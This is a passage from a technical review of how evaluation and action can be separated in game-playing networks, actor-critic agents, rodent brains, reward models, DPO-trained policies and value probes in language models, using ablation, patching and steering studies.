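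An experimenter who ablates only the finished agent would miss all three effects.

### When search uses the value head

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, uses its value head while it plays. So does Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built on the same design. Before each move, both programs search possible continuations one position at a time. The policy head guides which moves the search explores, and the value head evaluates the positions it reaches.

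Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule for Leela. At each position s, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits to all moves) / (1 + N(s,a))

P is the policy head's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and Q is the average of the value head's evaluations of the positions searched after it. The factor c controls how much P counts, and in Leela it grows slowly during the search. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the highest N.

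Suppose a position has two legal moves, a quiet one and a sacrifice, and the policy head gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The value head scores positions from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). It gives 0 to the position after the quiet move and 0.6 to the one after the sacrifice. For simplicity, assume that c = 1, that every visit to a given move returns the same value, and that the search begins by trying each move once.

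| | Quiet move | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Score after one visit each | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Visits out of 100 | 12 | 88 |
| Score after one visit each, value head set to 0 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Visits out of 100, value head set to 0 | 80 | 20 |

The engine plays the sacrifice when its value head is intact and the quiet move when the value head is set to zero. In the second case the search still runs, but it only reproduces the policy, and the visits divide 80 to 20, exactly matching the policy head's output. Deleting the value head's output can therefore reverse the choice of an agent that searches, but it changes nothing in an agent that acts from its policy head alone.

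Two details of Leela's search complicate this ablation. First, the search flips the sign of the evaluation at every move, because what is good for one player is bad for the other. Zero, which stands for even chances, is therefore a neutral replacement, but any other constant would help or harm a move depending on how deep the search had gone, so the usual argument for replacing a component with its mean doesn't apply. Second, the search scores checkmates and draws exactly, without the network. An engine with no value head could still find forced checkmates, so an experimenter should test it on positions where the advantage takes longer to become decisive.

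The value head also matters in training, because Leela's developers train the policy head to predict how the search divided its visits. In the example, the policy head outputs 80% for the quiet move and 20% for the sacrifice, and its training target would be 12% and 88%. Without the value head, the target would match the existing output, so the policy head could learn only from lines that reached the end of the game. After normal training, the policy head's own output includes much of what the value head contributed, and deleting the value head can't remove it.

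### The shared trunk

Leela's two heads share almost the whole network, a 15-layer transformer. Damaging the shared layers can therefore worsen both the forecasts and the moves, even if the damaged component only computes facts, such as which pieces are under attack, and doesn't evaluate anything.

Damage that affects only one head can also be misleading. As Sandmann and colleagues describe it, the trunk ends with 768 numbers for each square of the board. The value head first reduces these to 32, whereas the policy head's first layer keeps all 768. If the reduction is a single linear step followed by a simple function, at least 736 of the 768 dimensions have no effect on the value head. An experimenter could change the trunk's last layer along any of those dimensions and alter the moves without affecting the forecast. The sizes of the two heads would produce this apparent selective loss of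 action, whatever the trunk computes.

Ablation near the heads can show which information each head uses, but most of the computation happens earlier, in layers that both heads share. An alternative is to divide the network before training and compare what the two halves learn.

### What separate actors and critics represent

Raileanu and Fergus separated the actor from the critic to help agents play well on new levels. They trained their agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with program-generated levels. In the game Ninja, two levels can start in effectively the same way, and the best first action in both is to move right, but their agent needed 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other. The agent receives 10 points at the end, so with a discount of 0.99 per step, for example, the starting positions would be worth 7.9 and 6.1 points. A critic can predict this difference only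 by recognizing the level, perhaps from the colour of the background. If the actor shares the critic's trunk, it may also learn to depend on the background, and then fail on a new level.

The solution was to train a separate value network and to have the policy network also predict the advantage. Predicting the advantage replaced the critic's errors as the policy network's second training signal. The advantage compares actions within a position, so it depends less on how long the level is.

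In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured what the two networks represent after such a separation. Their simplest illustration is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. To act perfectly, the agent only needs to know whether the current part is defective, but to forecast its reward, it needs to know how many parts are left. If every correct decision earns one point and later points count in full, a perfect agent with seven parts left can expect seven points, whether or not the current part is defective. The ideal actor and the ideal critic therefore need entirely different information. An actor that received only the ideal critic's information could do no better than reject everything, because accepting a defective part ends the task early.

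Real agents were less extreme. Garcin and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If Z is a network's internal representation and V is the reward the agent went on to collect, then

I(Z;V) = H(Z) + H(V) − H(Z,V)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They estimated this and three similar quantities for PPO agents on Procgen. The table shows how each changed when they replaced a shared trunk with separate networks.

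| Information in the representation about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The reward still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action links one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Most of these changes fit the assembly-line picture. The actor came to represent more about actions and less about the level or how the game unfolds, and the critic did the reverse. The agents also played better with the two separated. A separated model outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters, so the gain didn't come merely from network size.

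The 37% increase in the actor's information about future reward is unexpected, since the actor was no longer trained to predict reward. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The actor might have become better at extracting information about value from its observations, or the observations themselves might have contained more of it. To distinguish these, they divided the information about value in the actor's representation by the information about value in its observations. This fraction hardly changed, but the observations contained more information about value. The critic had influenced the policy through the advantage, and the policy then led the agent to situations in which future reward was easier to predict.

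A probe trained on the actor would predict future reward better after the separation, even though the actor extracts no larger share of the value information available to it. Garcin and colleagues did not ablate the representations, so their results do not show whether the actor uses this information.

*Emergence of Value and Action Codes in Bimodular Spiking Actor–Critic Networks* describes a similar overlap in a model closer to the brain, a network with an actor module and a critic module that learned to choose between goods. The actor mainly represented differences in value between actions, and the critic represented the values of the goods, but neurons in both modules responded to several kinds of value. Dividing a network into two modules therefore doesn't confine information about value to the critic, and the actor may need some of it to choose well.

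Garcin and colleagues also found that fully separate PPO networks, with no value errors reaching the actor, did better than shared ones on both training and new levels. This conflicts with the earlier failure that Raileanu and Fergus reported. Differences in training settings may explain the conflict, so it is unclear how much an actor needs a critic to shape its representation.

### Ablating look-ahead in a chess network

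The most detailed ablations of a game-playing agent began with Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They tested whether Leela's network considers future moves internally or relies only on patterns in the current position. They studied the network without its search, so it had to choose each move in a single pass. Without search, it still has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

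The experimenters started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept the about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network could not. In each puzzle, the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. Leela's transformer treats every square of the board as a token, so the experimenters could intervene on the square where the third move would end.

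Some of Leela's attention heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move brings a rook to h4, rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares that the rook would then attack. The researchers set these connections to zero but kept the one back to the rook's starting square, so that the network could still represent the move but not its consequences.

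In 60% of the puzzles with lines longer than three moves, the ablation lowered the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 18%. Ablating the heads for other pieces, or the connections from a random square, had little effect, so the damage probably did not come from disturbing the network in general.

A second, much smaller ablation targeted head L12H12, in a late layer, which often moves information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting only the connection between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in just over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero together had a much smaller effect.

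These results are good evidence that the network uses information about future moves when it chooses a move. Considering a move's consequences is close to what people mean by evaluating it. But Jenner and colleagues measured only the policy head. The ablated connections might have carried an evaluation, such as "this line wins", or a fact, such as "the rook would give check". Ablating them might also have changed the value head's forecast, which would show that both heads use them.

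*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work, again measuring only the policy. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent's reply captures the piece that has just moved, and it mattered more in puzzles that end in checkmate. In longer puzzles without checkmate, another head, L12H17, was more active. Averaging over all puzzles would therefore underestimate the importance of both heads, and testing only one type of puzzle could miss one of them.

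Cruz also looked at 609 positions in which the network was almost evenly divided between two good first moves. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. We would expect this if the network compares the two lines and the comparison affects its choice without any external search. So the part of Leela that selects moves appears to do some evaluating, which is another reason not to equate evaluation with the value head.

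### When the network finds a move and rejects it

Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles that the network fails. They set the contributions of all layers after a chosen one to zero and applied the policy head to what remained, which showed the move the network would have chosen at that stage. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move was the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output, and called them forgotten puzzles.

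The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. Ablating the single connection in L12H12 still made the correct move less likely. Among the puzzles with clear signs of look-ahead in which the correct move ranked first just before the last layer, cutting the connection made the move lose first place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when the head's other 4,095 connections were cut. When Sandmann and colleagues also cut a similar connection in another head, which partly acts as a backup, the figure rose from 29.9% to 44.4%.

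In most forgotten puzzles, the last layer replaced the winning move, often a sacrifice, with a quieter one. Sandmann and colleagues think the network has learned a general preference for safe play that overrides its look-ahead. To test this with steering, they calculated a direction that makes the network place more weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and subtracted it from the activations at the second-to-last layer. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had failed before steering and failed 129 that it had solved. Random directions did much worse.

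The recovery doesn't prove that the network normally rejects the correct moves to play safe, since a push towards aggression would favour sacrifices whatever caused the failure. The last layer also makes the network much stronger overall. Removing it lowered the network's rating from 2,268 to 1,670 in a tournament between versions of the network.

The last layer's preference for safe moves may itself be an evaluation, since sacrifices usually lose and a network that rates them poorly will be right most of the time. Its conflict with the look-ahead may therefore be between two evaluations, one based on experience and the other on calculation. A readout of moves alone can't distinguish this from a conflict in which the look-ahead evaluates and the last layer acts out of habit.

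### Comparing Leela's two heads

Sandmann and colleagues also examined the value head in the forgotten puzzles. In 97.0% of them, it gave the position after the correct move a higher chance of winning than the position after the move the policy head chose. At first sight, this is a clear separation between evaluating and acting.

However, the policy head had received the puzzle position, whereas the value head had received positions in which the move had already been played. When both heads received the puzzle position, they agreed.

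| Average chance of winning, according to the value head | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| At the puzzle position | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| After the correct move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

The low figure of 21.6% doesn't necessarily mean that the value head misjudged the position. A value function forecasts the results of a particular policy, and this policy usually misses the winning move. Its value should equal the average of the values after each possible move, weighted by how likely the policy is to play it:

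V(s) = Σ π(m|s) · V(position after m)

Sandmann and colleagues calculated the right-hand side for the forgotten puzzles and got a 23.0% chance of winning. This was close to the value head's direct estimate, so that estimate was roughly consistent with what the policy head would do.

This makes it hard to separate evaluating from acting by comparing an agent's forecasts with its moves. If a fault in the action-producing layers makes the agent play badly, an accurate critic trained with that agent will forecast worse results. A pessimistic forecast can therefore come from a fault in acting as well as a fault in evaluating. Asking for the value of each position *after* a move avoids much of this problem, but it also makes evaluating a position easier than choosing a move.

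The value head did help the full engine. Leela solved none of the forgotten puzzles when it searched only one position, which amounts to playing the policy head's top move. It solved 53.7% with 8 positions and 99.1% with 2,048. But a larger search also finds checkmates using only the rules of chess, and 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. Repeating the search with the value head set to zero would separate this contribution from the value head's.

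One of their interventions changed only the policy. The policy head used the output of the second-to-last layer, while the value head still used the whole network. With a search of 8 positions, this raised the share of forgotten puzzles solved from 53.7% to 75.3%. On puzzles the network normally solves, it lowered the share solved from 100% to 76.7% with a single position, but searching 8 positions brought it back to 98.6%. A search with an intact value head can therefore make up for a lot of damage to the policy.

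None of the three Leela studies ablated a component of the trunk and reported the effects on both the forecast and the choice of move, which is the comparison a double dissociation requires. Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues all measured the effects of their ablations on the policy head. Sandmann and colleagues also compared the policy head with the value head, but only in the undamaged network.

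### Value signals in rats and mice

Miller and colleagues concluded that the orbitofrontal cortex in rats seems to work like a critic that is active only in learning. In their task, a rat chose between two ports, and its choice led to a second port that might give water. When the rat reached the second port, the activity of 36% of the recorded units varied with that port's expected value. At most 7% varied with the difference in value between the two ports the rat chose between.

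The researchers used a light-sensitive protein to silence the region for a few seconds at a time in nine rats. Silencing it while the rat was at the second port made the next choice depend less on earlier trials. Silencing it afterwards, up to the next choice, had no clear effect. Light had no effect in four rats without the protein.

Timing can't settle the question, because a rat might decide on its next choice while it is still drinking. So Miller and colleagues simulated three kinds of damage in a model of the rats' behaviour, and looked at how much each past outcome would still influence the next choice:

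- If values count for less in *choosing*, every past outcome loses influence.
- If the latest reward counts for less in *learning*, only the latest outcome loses influence.
- If the old value counts for less in *learning*, earlier outcomes lose influence but the latest one does not.

The last prediction follows from how the model learns. Suppose the new value of a port is half its old value plus half the latest reward, where water counts as 1 and no water as 0. After a trial without water, a value of 0.8 falls to 0.4, and a value of 0.2 falls to 0.1. If silencing replaces the old value with an average of 0.5, the new value is 0.25 in both cases. It no longer reflects whether the port's earlier history was good or bad, but it still depends on the latest result, since water on that trial would have made it 0.75.

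The rats' behavior matched this pattern. Silencing during an outcome significantly reduced the influence of the two previous outcomes, but not of that outcome itself. With only nine rats, the study could have missed a small effect on the latest outcome's influence. Still, the pattern is hard to explain as damage to choosing, which should have weakened the influence of all the outcomes.

*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reached the opposite conclusion about a similar region. The mice chose between water and sugar water by licking one of two spouts. The odour at each spout indicated which drink it offered, and the odour's concentration indicated how much. The experimenters used light to silence the region in seven mice during the offers and the choice. In every mouse, choices became more variable, and how much of one drink the mouse would accept in exchange for the other changed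 erratically between sessions. The same light had no such effect in three control mice.

The experimenters mixed silenced and normal trials at random. Damage to learning would carry over from silenced trials to the normal ones that followed, so it can't easily explain why choices were worse on silenced trials. This is strong evidence that the region affects choice in this task, but it doesn't show that the region supplies the values. The experiment measured only choices, and a mouse that had trouble comparing the offers or using the odours could also choose erratically.

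Miller and colleagues discuss several ways to reconcile the two studies. Their own rats received only water, so the region might matter only for choices between different kinds of goods, such as flavours, although silencing it had no effect when other rats chose between flavours. Rats and mice might also differ. Or the region might help the animal revise its policy whenever new information arrives. In the rats' task that information is the outcome, so revision would happen between trials and look like learning, while the mice get new information from the pair of offers and would revise just before the choice, which would look like choosing. This idea fits other experiments, in which silencing the region disrupted rats' choices between flavours when they had just eaten their fill of one flavour, or when two familiar flavours appeared together for the first time.

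AlphaZero's value head likewise both shapes the policy during training and helps select each move. If the orbitofrontal cortex works similarly, the rat and mouse results could both be correct, and the effect of silencing it would depend on when the animal has to revise its policy.

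## Reward models as isolated evaluators

In a chess network, the value head and the policy head share most of their layers, so damage to those layers can harm both forecasts and moves. A reward model avoids this problem because it has no policy and only scores responses that another model has written. Developers use the scores to train that model or to pick the best of several responses. When they are picking, damage to the reward model can change which response they choose but not the responses themselves.

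A reward model is built to evaluate responses, but it has to read a response before scoring it. Damage to either ability will make its scores wrong.

### How a reward model is built

Developers usually start with a language model that can already predict text. As *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) explains, this model supplies the understanding of language that scoring requires. The developers replace its unembedding matrix with a single list of weights, w. The score of a response is then

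r = w·h + b

where h is the hidden vector at the last token of the response and b is a constant. If h has 4,096 numbers, so does w, which makes the scoring head a tiny part of a model with eight billion parameters.

The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the probability that people prefer A to B is

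P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 88%. Training adjusts the scoring head, and normally the layers beneath it too, to make the recorded preferences more probable.

A reward model's predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the preferences unchanged. An ablation that lowers every score by 5 points therefore doesn't harm the model's judgement. Ablation experiments should measure how often the better response still gets the higher score, rather than the average score.

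### Where reading ends and scoring begins

In a reward model, the original language model may contribute to the scoring, along with the new head, as well as doing the reading. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

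Across ten reward models and 54 versions of the prompt, those built on Llama tended to rank words about individual achievement higher, while those built on Gemma tended to rank words about relationships higher. The underlying language models showed the same differences in their token probabilities before any preference training. One-word answers are a narrow test, and the differences were of medium size, but reward models seem to inherit some preferences from the language model layers they use to process text.

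Even at the last layer, scores alone can't separate the two jobs. Suppose a unit direction d in the final hidden vector represents how polite a response is. An experimenter could project d out of the hidden vector, or out of the head's weights:

w·(h − (h·d)d) = (w − (w·d)d)·h

The two sides are equal for every response, even though the model on the left has lost the information about politeness and the model on the right still has it but gives it no weight. Telling these cases apart requires a readout other than the score.

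Some reward models are easier to divide into reading and scoring than others. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a design that traces each score to a small number of interpretable features. Computing the features roughly corresponds to reading, and weighting them to scoring. Ordinary reward models may not divide so neatly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five of them, including biases towards longer or more flattering responses, and found that linear interventions could treat some biases but not others.

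### Splitting the score by layer

Because the residual stream is a running total, multiplying each part of it by w splits the score into contributions from each layer:

r = w·(starting vector) + Σ w·(attention output) + Σ w·(feed-forward output) + b

The sums run over all the attention layers and feed-forward layers, the latter being the transformer's ordinary layers of neurons. Researchers call this direct attribution. Normalization complicates it slightly because it rescales the final vector by an amount that depends on the whole vector, so the split is exact only once that scale is fixed.

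In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) applied this method to two open reward models, each with 32 attention layers and 32 feed-forward layers. Skywork-Reward has a single scoring head. ArmoRM scores a response on 19 objectives and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. The data were about 695 response pairs from RewardBench, a standard benchmark, and covered helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity.

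In direct attribution, the largest contributions in Skywork usually came from the last three feed-forward layers. In ArmoRM, the last feed-forward layer was nearly as dominant, but the other large contributions were more scattered. Nadaf also multiplied the running total after each layer by w to see where the preferred response began to score higher. The score gap reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network in Skywork, and between 64% and 78% of the way through in ArmoRM, depending on the category.

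Nadaf then used activation patching, copying each component's activations from the worse response into the run on the better one. The results for one helpfulness pair in Skywork differed greatly from the attributions.

| Rank | Direct attribution | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Last feed-forward layer (5.60) | First feed-forward layer (30.31) |
| 2 | Second-to-last feed-forward layer (1.90) | Second feed-forward layer (11.53) |
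| 3 | Third-to-last feed-forward layer (0.91) | First attention layer (6.09) |

For a correctness pair, the largest patching effects came from three attention layers in the middle of the network. Nadaf ranked all 64 components by each method and correlated the rankings. The correlation averaged −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM (1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse).

### Why attribution and patching disagree

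Direct attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the score, not what later layers do with the component's output. Suppose an early layer adds 0.1 points directly, and a later layer uses its output to add another 4. Direct attribution credits the early layer with 0.1 points and the later layer with 4. But ablating the early layer lowers the score by 4.1, because the later layer's contribution depends on the early layer's output.

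The two methods also covered different tokens. Nadaf's attributions used only the last token, whereas the patching replaced activations throughout the response. An early layer can have most of its effect at other tokens, and later attention layers can bring the results to the last token. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) shows how much the choice of token can matter. Patching the residual stream only at the final token had no detectable effect in the first 20 of the model's 36 layers on whether it answered "short" or "long".

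These differences explain why early layers matter more under patching, but not why patching the late feed-forward layers had almost no effect. Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, where parallel paths compensate for a missing late layer. That can't be right for the last feed-forward layer, because only normalization and the scoring head come after it. If that layer contributes 5.60 points more to the better response's score than to the worse one's, replacing its output at the last token with the output from the worse response should lower the better response's score by roughly 5.60 points.

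A likelier explanation is that the patch never reached the last token. The two responses in a pair usually differ in length, and Nadaf's software copies activations only along the length they share. If the better response is longer, its last token keeps its own activations, so patching the last feed-forward layer can't change the score. Repeating the experiment with responses of equal length, or with their last tokens aligned, would test this.

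The size of the first feed-forward layer's effect is also suspicious. Helpfulness pairs in Skywork differed by 6.4 points on average, yet patching this layer changed the score by 30.31. Patching in information from the worse response should lower the score by only about the difference between the two responses' scores. But the software matches tokens by position, so it combines the embedding of, say, the fifth word of one response with the first layer's output for the fifth word of the other, which may be unrelated. Later layers then receive a mixture that never occurs when the model runs normally. Heimersheim and Nanda's prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre avoid this problem because they differ only in the name of the landmark.

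The correlations, which ranged from −0.445 to +0.125, come from only six comparisons, because Nadaf compared the methods on only the first pair in each of three categories. For ArmoRM, the attributions also used the plain average of the 19 objectives' weights, although the model weights the objectives differently for each prompt. The study is good evidence that direct attribution can be badly misleading about causes, which Nadaf presents as its main lesson, but it is weak evidence that the true correlation in reward models is negative.

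An estimate that includes effects through later layers can do much better. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate the result of patching. In one robot-control model, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.972 with the real patching effects. In another, the estimate for one kind of change was strongly positive but the real effect was negative, so the approximation needs to be checked in each new model.

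### Telling a reading deficit from a scoring deficit

Even if better-aligned patches confirmed that the first feed-forward layer has a large effect, this wouldn't make it an evaluator. A model that can't identify the words in a response can't score the response, just as a monkey that can't see moving dots can't judge their direction.

After ablating a component of a reward model, the experimenter needs to check whether the model can still report the text's content. One way is to add output heads to the intact model before the ablation and train them to answer questions about the text, with all the other weights frozen. The experimenter then ablates the component and measures both the reward head and the new heads. The language model's original unembedding matrix might also work, but preference training may have changed the layers so much that the matrix can no longer decode their output.

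Suppose the prompt asks how many legs a spider has, and one response says eight and the other says six. The table shows the expected percentage of correct answers after completely ablating a component with only one job, assuming guesses are correct 50% of the time.

| Job of the ablated component | Which number does the response give? | How many legs does a spider have? | Does the correct response score higher? |
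|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Recalling the fact | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Turning the comparison into a score | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Recalling the fact is separate from both reading and scoring, so a control that tested only the content would wrongly count a loss of recall as a loss of evaluation. Other preferences, such as one for polite responses, would need different questions. The questions also have to be detailed enough, because a model that can still report which language a response is in may have lost information about the one word that made the response wrong.

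Steering the final hidden vector can't replace this control. Nadaf found directions for six concepts, including agreement and formality, and added them to the activations, by default at the last layer. Skywork's score rose almost linearly, and for every concept the slope was about 2.9 times the direction's alignment with the head's weight vector, w. This follows from r = w·h + b for any direction added just before the head, even one the model never uses. Steering at an earlier layer would be more informative, because later layers would have to respond to the change.

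### When the policy is also the reward model

Developers can also train a language model on preference pairs without building a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the usual goal of earning a high reward while staying close to a reference model, normally the language model before preference training. The best policy for this goal is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

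where x is the prompt, y is a response, β sets how strongly the policy has to stay close to the reference, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. Rafailov and colleagues put the remaining term into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the policy directly. The trained policy generates responses, and its log probabilities relative to the reference model's serve as an implicit reward.

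Suppose β = 0.1 and the two models give two responses these log probabilities.

| Response | Reference model | Policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −50 | −45 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| B | −40 | −42 | 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 |

The difference in reward is 0.7, so the implicit reward model gives A a 67% chance of being the preferred response. Yet the policy is about twenty times as likely to write B, because B's log probability is still 3 higher. Training has made A more likely than before, but still less likely than B. The scores and the behaviour come from the same log probabilities, but because they favour different responses, someone might infer that there is a separate evaluator that the policy does not follow.

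A model can score responses accurately and still be unable to write a correct one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* describes models trained to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward models picked the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for models with a separate scoring head, but they couldn't write a single correct route. The paper proves that this is possible because an implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has grown, not on how large it is. With a scaling factor of β = 0.1, a lead of 0.5 in reward requires the correct route's probability to grow only about 150 times as much as the wrong one's, so a route that starts with a probability of one in a trillion will still almost never appear.

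The readout also affects what the evaluation responds to. In another experiment, the models learned to prefer responses that agreed with a statement. Both kinds of reward model were perfect on the original wording, and those with a scoring head remained perfect on paraphrases, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time on paraphrases. The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the reward of one response can lower that of another with the same meaning. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, an implicit reward from a DPO-trained model scored 55.4, while four explicit reward models of similar size scored between 61.9 and 70.0. However, those four models also had different training data.

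### Extracting rewards from other language models

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that even a language model with no preference training contains a usable reward. They treat the scores it gives to tokens as soft action values, which makes the reward for writing token a after text s

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

where s′ is the text with the new token added and α is a temperature. Over a whole response, each V cancels against the next, leaving only the value of the prompt. Ranking responses to the same prompt by this reward therefore means ranking them by their total log probability.

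On RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired responses, the method chose correctly 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for a Skywork model trained on preferences. When Li and colleagues used the reward to train a mathematics model, its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8.

But the argument assumes that the training text is close to what an expert would write, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes clear. Text with common mistakes doesn't meet this condition. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) identifies another problem, that log probability favours trivial text in open-ended writing. It addresses this by comparing a specialist model with a general one, which brings back something like DPO's reference model.

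Christian and colleagues extend the idea to any two models by treating one as a version of the other trained for some reward. The log of the ratio of the probabilities the two models give a token then gives the reward, but very rare tokens can dominate it. If a token's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the log ratio is 6.9. If the probability of "Freedom" rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the log ratio is only 0.69, although this change affects what the model writes far more. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives about 0.000000003 for the rare token and 0.21 for "Freedom".

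### What an implicit reward means for ablation

Every ablation that changes a policy's probabilities also changes its implicit reward. If the reference model stays intact, the change in a response's reward is exactly β times the change in its log probability. An ablation therefore can't change the gap in reward between two responses without also changing the odds of writing one instead of the other, or the reverse. Suppose an ablation lowers the log probability of response A in the table by 4 and that of B by 1. The gap in reward falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and the odds of writing A instead of B fall by a factor of about 20.

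In Li and colleagues' description, the policy generates text and its token scores evaluate that text. Generation and evaluation come from the same numbers, as in Nachum and colleagues' algorithm, so an experimenter can't ablate one without the other.

A double dissociation could still appear if the experimenter tested scoring and writing on different responses. An ablation that lowers the log probabilities of responses A and B by 10 each, and makes nonsense more likely, would ruin the model's writing but leave its ranking of A and B intact. Another ablation might reverse the model's ranking of two Hamiltonian routes that it would almost never write, and leave its normal writing unchanged. Together these results would suggest that the evaluator and actor are separate, even though both readouts are log probabilities from one output layer. Experimenters can guard against this error by comparing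 the two readouts on the same responses.

Ablating the reference model as well can be similarly misleading, because it can make a component seem only to help produce text. If the same ablation lowers a response's log probability by 10 in both models, the policy becomes much less likely to write that response, but the response's implicit reward doesn't change. This would show only that preference training hadn't altered what the component contributes to that response.

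Studies of policies after preference training have trouble separating evaluating from acting when they measure preference by what the model is likely to write. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, copied activations from an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the original model, one layer at a time. On 80 pairs of responses, copying activations from the middle layers caused the largest increase in the log probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Chaudhury interprets this as evidence of a "directed reward signal", but a layer that made the model better at writing in the preferred style, without evaluating anything, would have the same effect.

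In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) set single components to zero and measured how strongly the model still favoured a target behaviour over the alternatives. On the same input, some components supported the behaviour and others opposed it, and in some cases removing one component reversed the outcome. DPO could weaken the opposing effect but did not always remove it. A policy that behaves as people prefer may therefore still contain components that oppose that behaviour, but these could be either evaluations that favour a different response or simply writing habits.

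An experimenter can test more by asking the model for a judgement in a separate run. *TOPReward* (2026) gets such judgements for robots by showing a model a video, asking whether the robot completed its task, and using the log probability of "True" as the reward. With a language model, an experimenter could ablate the same component once while the model judges a finished response and once while it writes a new one. Unlike the implicit reward, the probability of "True" isn't calculated from the probability of writing the response. But the model still has to produce "True" as a token, so the experiment would still need the controls for a damaged answer, such as reversing the question so that "False" becomes the favourable reply.

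## Neurons in language models that predict success

While a language model works on a problem, its activations may contain an estimate of whether it will succeed, separate from the probabilities of the words it writes. Xu and colleagues tested several models, mainly on mathematics problems, and could read this estimate from fewer than 1% of the coordinates of the residual stream (the individual numbers in each token's vector). They then set those coordinates to zero in one layer at a time. Averaged over the four layers they tried, one model solved only about a quarter as many problems as before.

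### Training a probe to predict success

They trained a small two-layer network, the value probe, on the activations of one layer to read the estimate. After every token, the probe outputs a forecast V of the probability that the model will finish with a correct answer. Like a critic, it learns from prediction errors through temporal difference learning. The only reward comes at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With practically no discounting, each earlier error is the change from one forecast to the next, and the last error is the reward minus the final forecast. Suppose the probe's last three forecasts are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the answer turns out to be wrong. The errors are +0.3, +0.2 and −0.9, and training reduces their squares. Only the last error depends on the actual result, but as training lowers the final forecast, it tends to lower the earlier ones too.

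Xu and colleagues then removed the coordinates on which the probe's weights were smallest. They tested the remaining probe before the model had written any of its answer, using the AUC, which is the chance that the probe gives a higher forecast to a problem the model will solve than to one it will fail. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the AUC hardly fell even when only 1% of the coordinates remained. They call these coordinates value neurons, although each one is a running total of contributions from many ordinary neurons and attention heads. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they used for most ablations, 1% is about 36 of 3,584 coordinates.

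This shows that a few coordinates are enough for the probe, but not that the others lack the information. Success is a yes-or-no outcome, so a single number can summarize all the information the activations contain about it. A network could copy that number into hundreds of coordinates, and a probe would still need only a few.

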